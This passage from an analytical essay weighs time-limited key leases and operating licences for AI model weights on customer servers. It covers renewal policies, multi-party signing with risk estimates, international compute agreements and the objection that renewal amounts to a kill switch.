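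$$L_b + L_m$$

If the broker's permission lasts 28 days and each server's lease lasts 7, a server can run for up to 35 days without renewal from the developer. The developer can reduce this to 28 days by having the broker set every lease to expire no later than the broker's own permission.

Someone has to visit the site to renew the leases anyway, so they can inspect it on the same visit. An auditor who counted the servers before handing over the next renewal would catch a customer who had sold some of them, although the buyer could use those servers until their current leases ran out. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS Action Fund, lists on-site audits as one way for disconnected sites to comply, and certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips as another.

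### Putting the lease into a key-release policy

OPAQUE's open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, already gives developers a format for what amounts to a key lease. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that a manifest identifies a set of weights and includes a policy signed by the model's builder and a custodian, who operates the service that releases the key. After release, the software that runs the model must renew its authorisation within a period the policy sets, or stop serving and wipe the key.

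The standard therefore covers both renewal and expiry. An honest site can run offline for as long as its last renewal remains valid, and an isolated holder gets the same amount of time. For the foreign cloud site, a developer could write a policy with these terms:

- the identity of the encrypted weights
- the measurements of the serving software that may receive the key
- evidence from both the processor and the GPUs
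- a maximum of 13 hours between renewals
- an end to service, and erasure of the key, if a renewal doesn't arrive

The serving software can enforce a token limit and make the hourly renewal attempts, and the customer can't change that software without failing the measurement check. The developer would have to add the list of permitted processors and the signal-delay check to whatever service grants the renewals.

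Siddique leaves the most difficult parts to the people who deploy the standard, who have to connect the renewal rule to the loop that serves requests and find a suitable clock. Siddique also warns that a change of state in the Python software doesn't prove that a production system has erased the key from memory. A developer should test these parts first, because an isolated holder can ignore everything else in the policy once the key has arrived. Some of the standard's conformance checks cover custody while the model is running, but they test only the reference software.

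If the customer is the custodian, the builder's signature fixes the terms but may give the builder no say over each renewal, so a customer who decided to keep the model could go on renewing it. The developer should run the renewal service itself or choose a custodian who would refuse to renew in that case.

### Who signs the renewals

The developer is the obvious party to renew a key lease, because it knows which customers have paid, which contracts have ended and which servers are missing. It also has the strongest commercial reason to abuse that power, for instance by threatening to let a lease lapse during a price dispute. If the developer goes bankrupt, its customers' models stop running when their leases expire.

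A chip vendor already runs attestation services and could handle renewals for many developers at once. But it wouldn't know about the contracts, and it profits from chip sales. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, whom it calls the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest and is the natural body to issue an operating licence, but its decisions will be open to political pressure.

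The parties can share the power if each renewal needs several signatures, as Petrie suggests for operating licences. With $m$ signatures required from a group of $n$ signers, a thief has to steal $m$ keys to forge a renewal. Renewals stop if

$$n - m + 1$$

signers refuse or lose their keys. Suppose that each signer has a 1 per cent chance per year of having its key stolen and a separate 1 per cent chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

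| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can forge renewals | Chance that lost keys stop renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring every signer to approve a renewal is the worst arrangement for honest customers, because any one signer can stop their models. Requiring two of three signers is better than relying on a single signer in both respects. The benefit will be smaller than the table shows if all the signers use the same security hardware or work under the same government, because one flaw or court order could then affect several of them.

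A government might force a signer to keep renewing leases for servers it has seized, or to stop renewing a rival country's. If each renewal needs two of three signers, and each signer is in a different country, one government acting alone could do neither. A larger group resists pressure better but takes longer to organise, so it suits a four-week lease more than one that needs a signature every hour. For short leases, the group could instead approve a list of devices once a month and let a single automated server sign the hourly renewals for them. If the devices checked the group's approval as well as the server's signature, someone who broke into that server could forge renewals only until the approval expired.

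A stolen signing key does less harm with a key lease than with an operating licence. The signing key can't decrypt weights, so under a key lease it is useful only to someone who also has a provisioned accelerator whose lease is still running. With an operating licence, the thief could use the signing key to forge a licence and restart a halted chip years later.

Recovery is also easier with a key lease. The public key used to check renewals can be part of the serving software, so the developer can replace it by releasing a new version and having each server request the model key again. The developer can also include a backup public key from the start, in case it loses the first private key. If the signing key is stolen, an isolated device won't receive the new version and will accept the stolen key's signatures as long as its lease lasts. With a 13-hour lease, the thief has to obtain the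 device and the signing key within half a day of each other.

### Licences under an international agreement

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international "Compute Pause Button" to halt the training of dangerously powerful models by restricting access to computing power. Its technical tools include offline licensing, limits on total computation, and rules about which chips may connect to one another. Regulators who wanted a pause could stop issuing licences, and chips would halt as their allowances ran out. The paper compares chip licensing to employers withholding income tax from wages, since both act before anyone can break the rules. It doesn't assume that governments are ready to do this, and acknowledges that mechanisms that alter hardware need more development.

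The same paper mentions $10^{25}$ operations as a training threshold that regulatory proposals often cite. This gives a rough idea of how long an operating licence could be. If $N$ chips each perform $s$ useful operations per second, they reach the threshold after

$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{N s}$$

An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 2.9 days, 5,000 chips in 58 days, and one eight-chip server in 99 years. A treaty that covers only training could therefore exempt the single server. Developers would still need their own key leases to stop a thief from running a stolen model on it.

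The most dangerous isolated holder under such an agreement would be a government that withdrew from it and kept every chip on its territory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume opponents of this kind and doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They consider a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure especially promising, and think engineers could probably design and test one in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Until such a device exists, they expect verification to rely heavily on physical inspections.

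Two rival powers would also have trouble deciding who signs the licences. If each government licenses its own chips, one that breaks the agreement can keep renewing its own licences. If every licence needs both governments' signatures, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Adding neutral countries and requiring a majority avoids both problems in theory, but a great power would have to let other states decide whether its AI industry could run. Inspections may be easier to accept, because a government can expel inspectors without losing the use of its chips.

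### The objection that renewal is a kill switch

According to the CAIS Action Fund, NVIDIA's position on its chips is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains why many security specialists agree, and it opposes several measures, including RAND's proposal for offline licensing. The Center's main concern is that attackers could exploit the mechanism that limits the chips and disable American-made chips everywhere, along with the systems that depend on them. If those systems are in hospitals or critical infrastructure, people could die. Old chips would also keep their vulnerabilities long after the rules had changed.

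The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The center also argues that foreign buyers, worried about security and control over their data, might turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

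The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks are nothing like Clipper because they need no new hardware, can't read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies instead of secretly by a government. It adds that a chip that failed a check would keep computing normally. This is a good defence of location checks, but it concedes most of the argument against operating licences, because a chip does stop when its licence isn't renewed. An authority could stop a hospital's computers by withholding a signature, with much the same effect as sending an "off" command.

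With licensing, an attacker who breaks into the renewal service or blocks access to it can't stop a device until its current lease runs out, so operators have a warning they wouldn't have with an off command. If leases last 13 hours and are renewed hourly, the attack has to last at least 12 hours before any model stops, and engineers can use that time to restore the service. A longer lease therefore makes sabotage harder, but it also makes theft more rewarding.

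The objection is much weaker against a key lease, because the customer can load another model onto the same chips, including one with public weights. A hospital could keep such a model on standby. An attacker who took over one developer's renewal service could stop only that developer's models, whereas one who controlled a worldwide licensing authority could eventually stop every chip. A key lease also passes the CAIS Action Fund's three tests, since it can be ordinary software, doesn't need to read the customer's data, and appears in a policy the customer has agreed to.

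But a government that uses a foreign company's model for important work still has good reason to worry. A standby model may be much less capable, and staff may have built their procedures around the one that stops. The company's own government might order it to withhold renewals. Customers who use the model over the internet can already be cut off this way, without 12 hours' notice, so running a leased copy on their own premises is an improvement. Owning a copy outright would be better still, but the developer of a valuable model may not be willing to sell one.

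Joint signing could make the lease more acceptable to such a customer. The developer, an independent custodian and a body chosen by the customer's government could each hold a signing key, and any two of them could renew the lease. The developer couldn't switch the model off alone, and a government that seized the servers couldn't keep them running without persuading the developer or the custodian. The developer would have to accept that the custodian and the government's chosen body could together keep its model running after the developer wanted to stop it.
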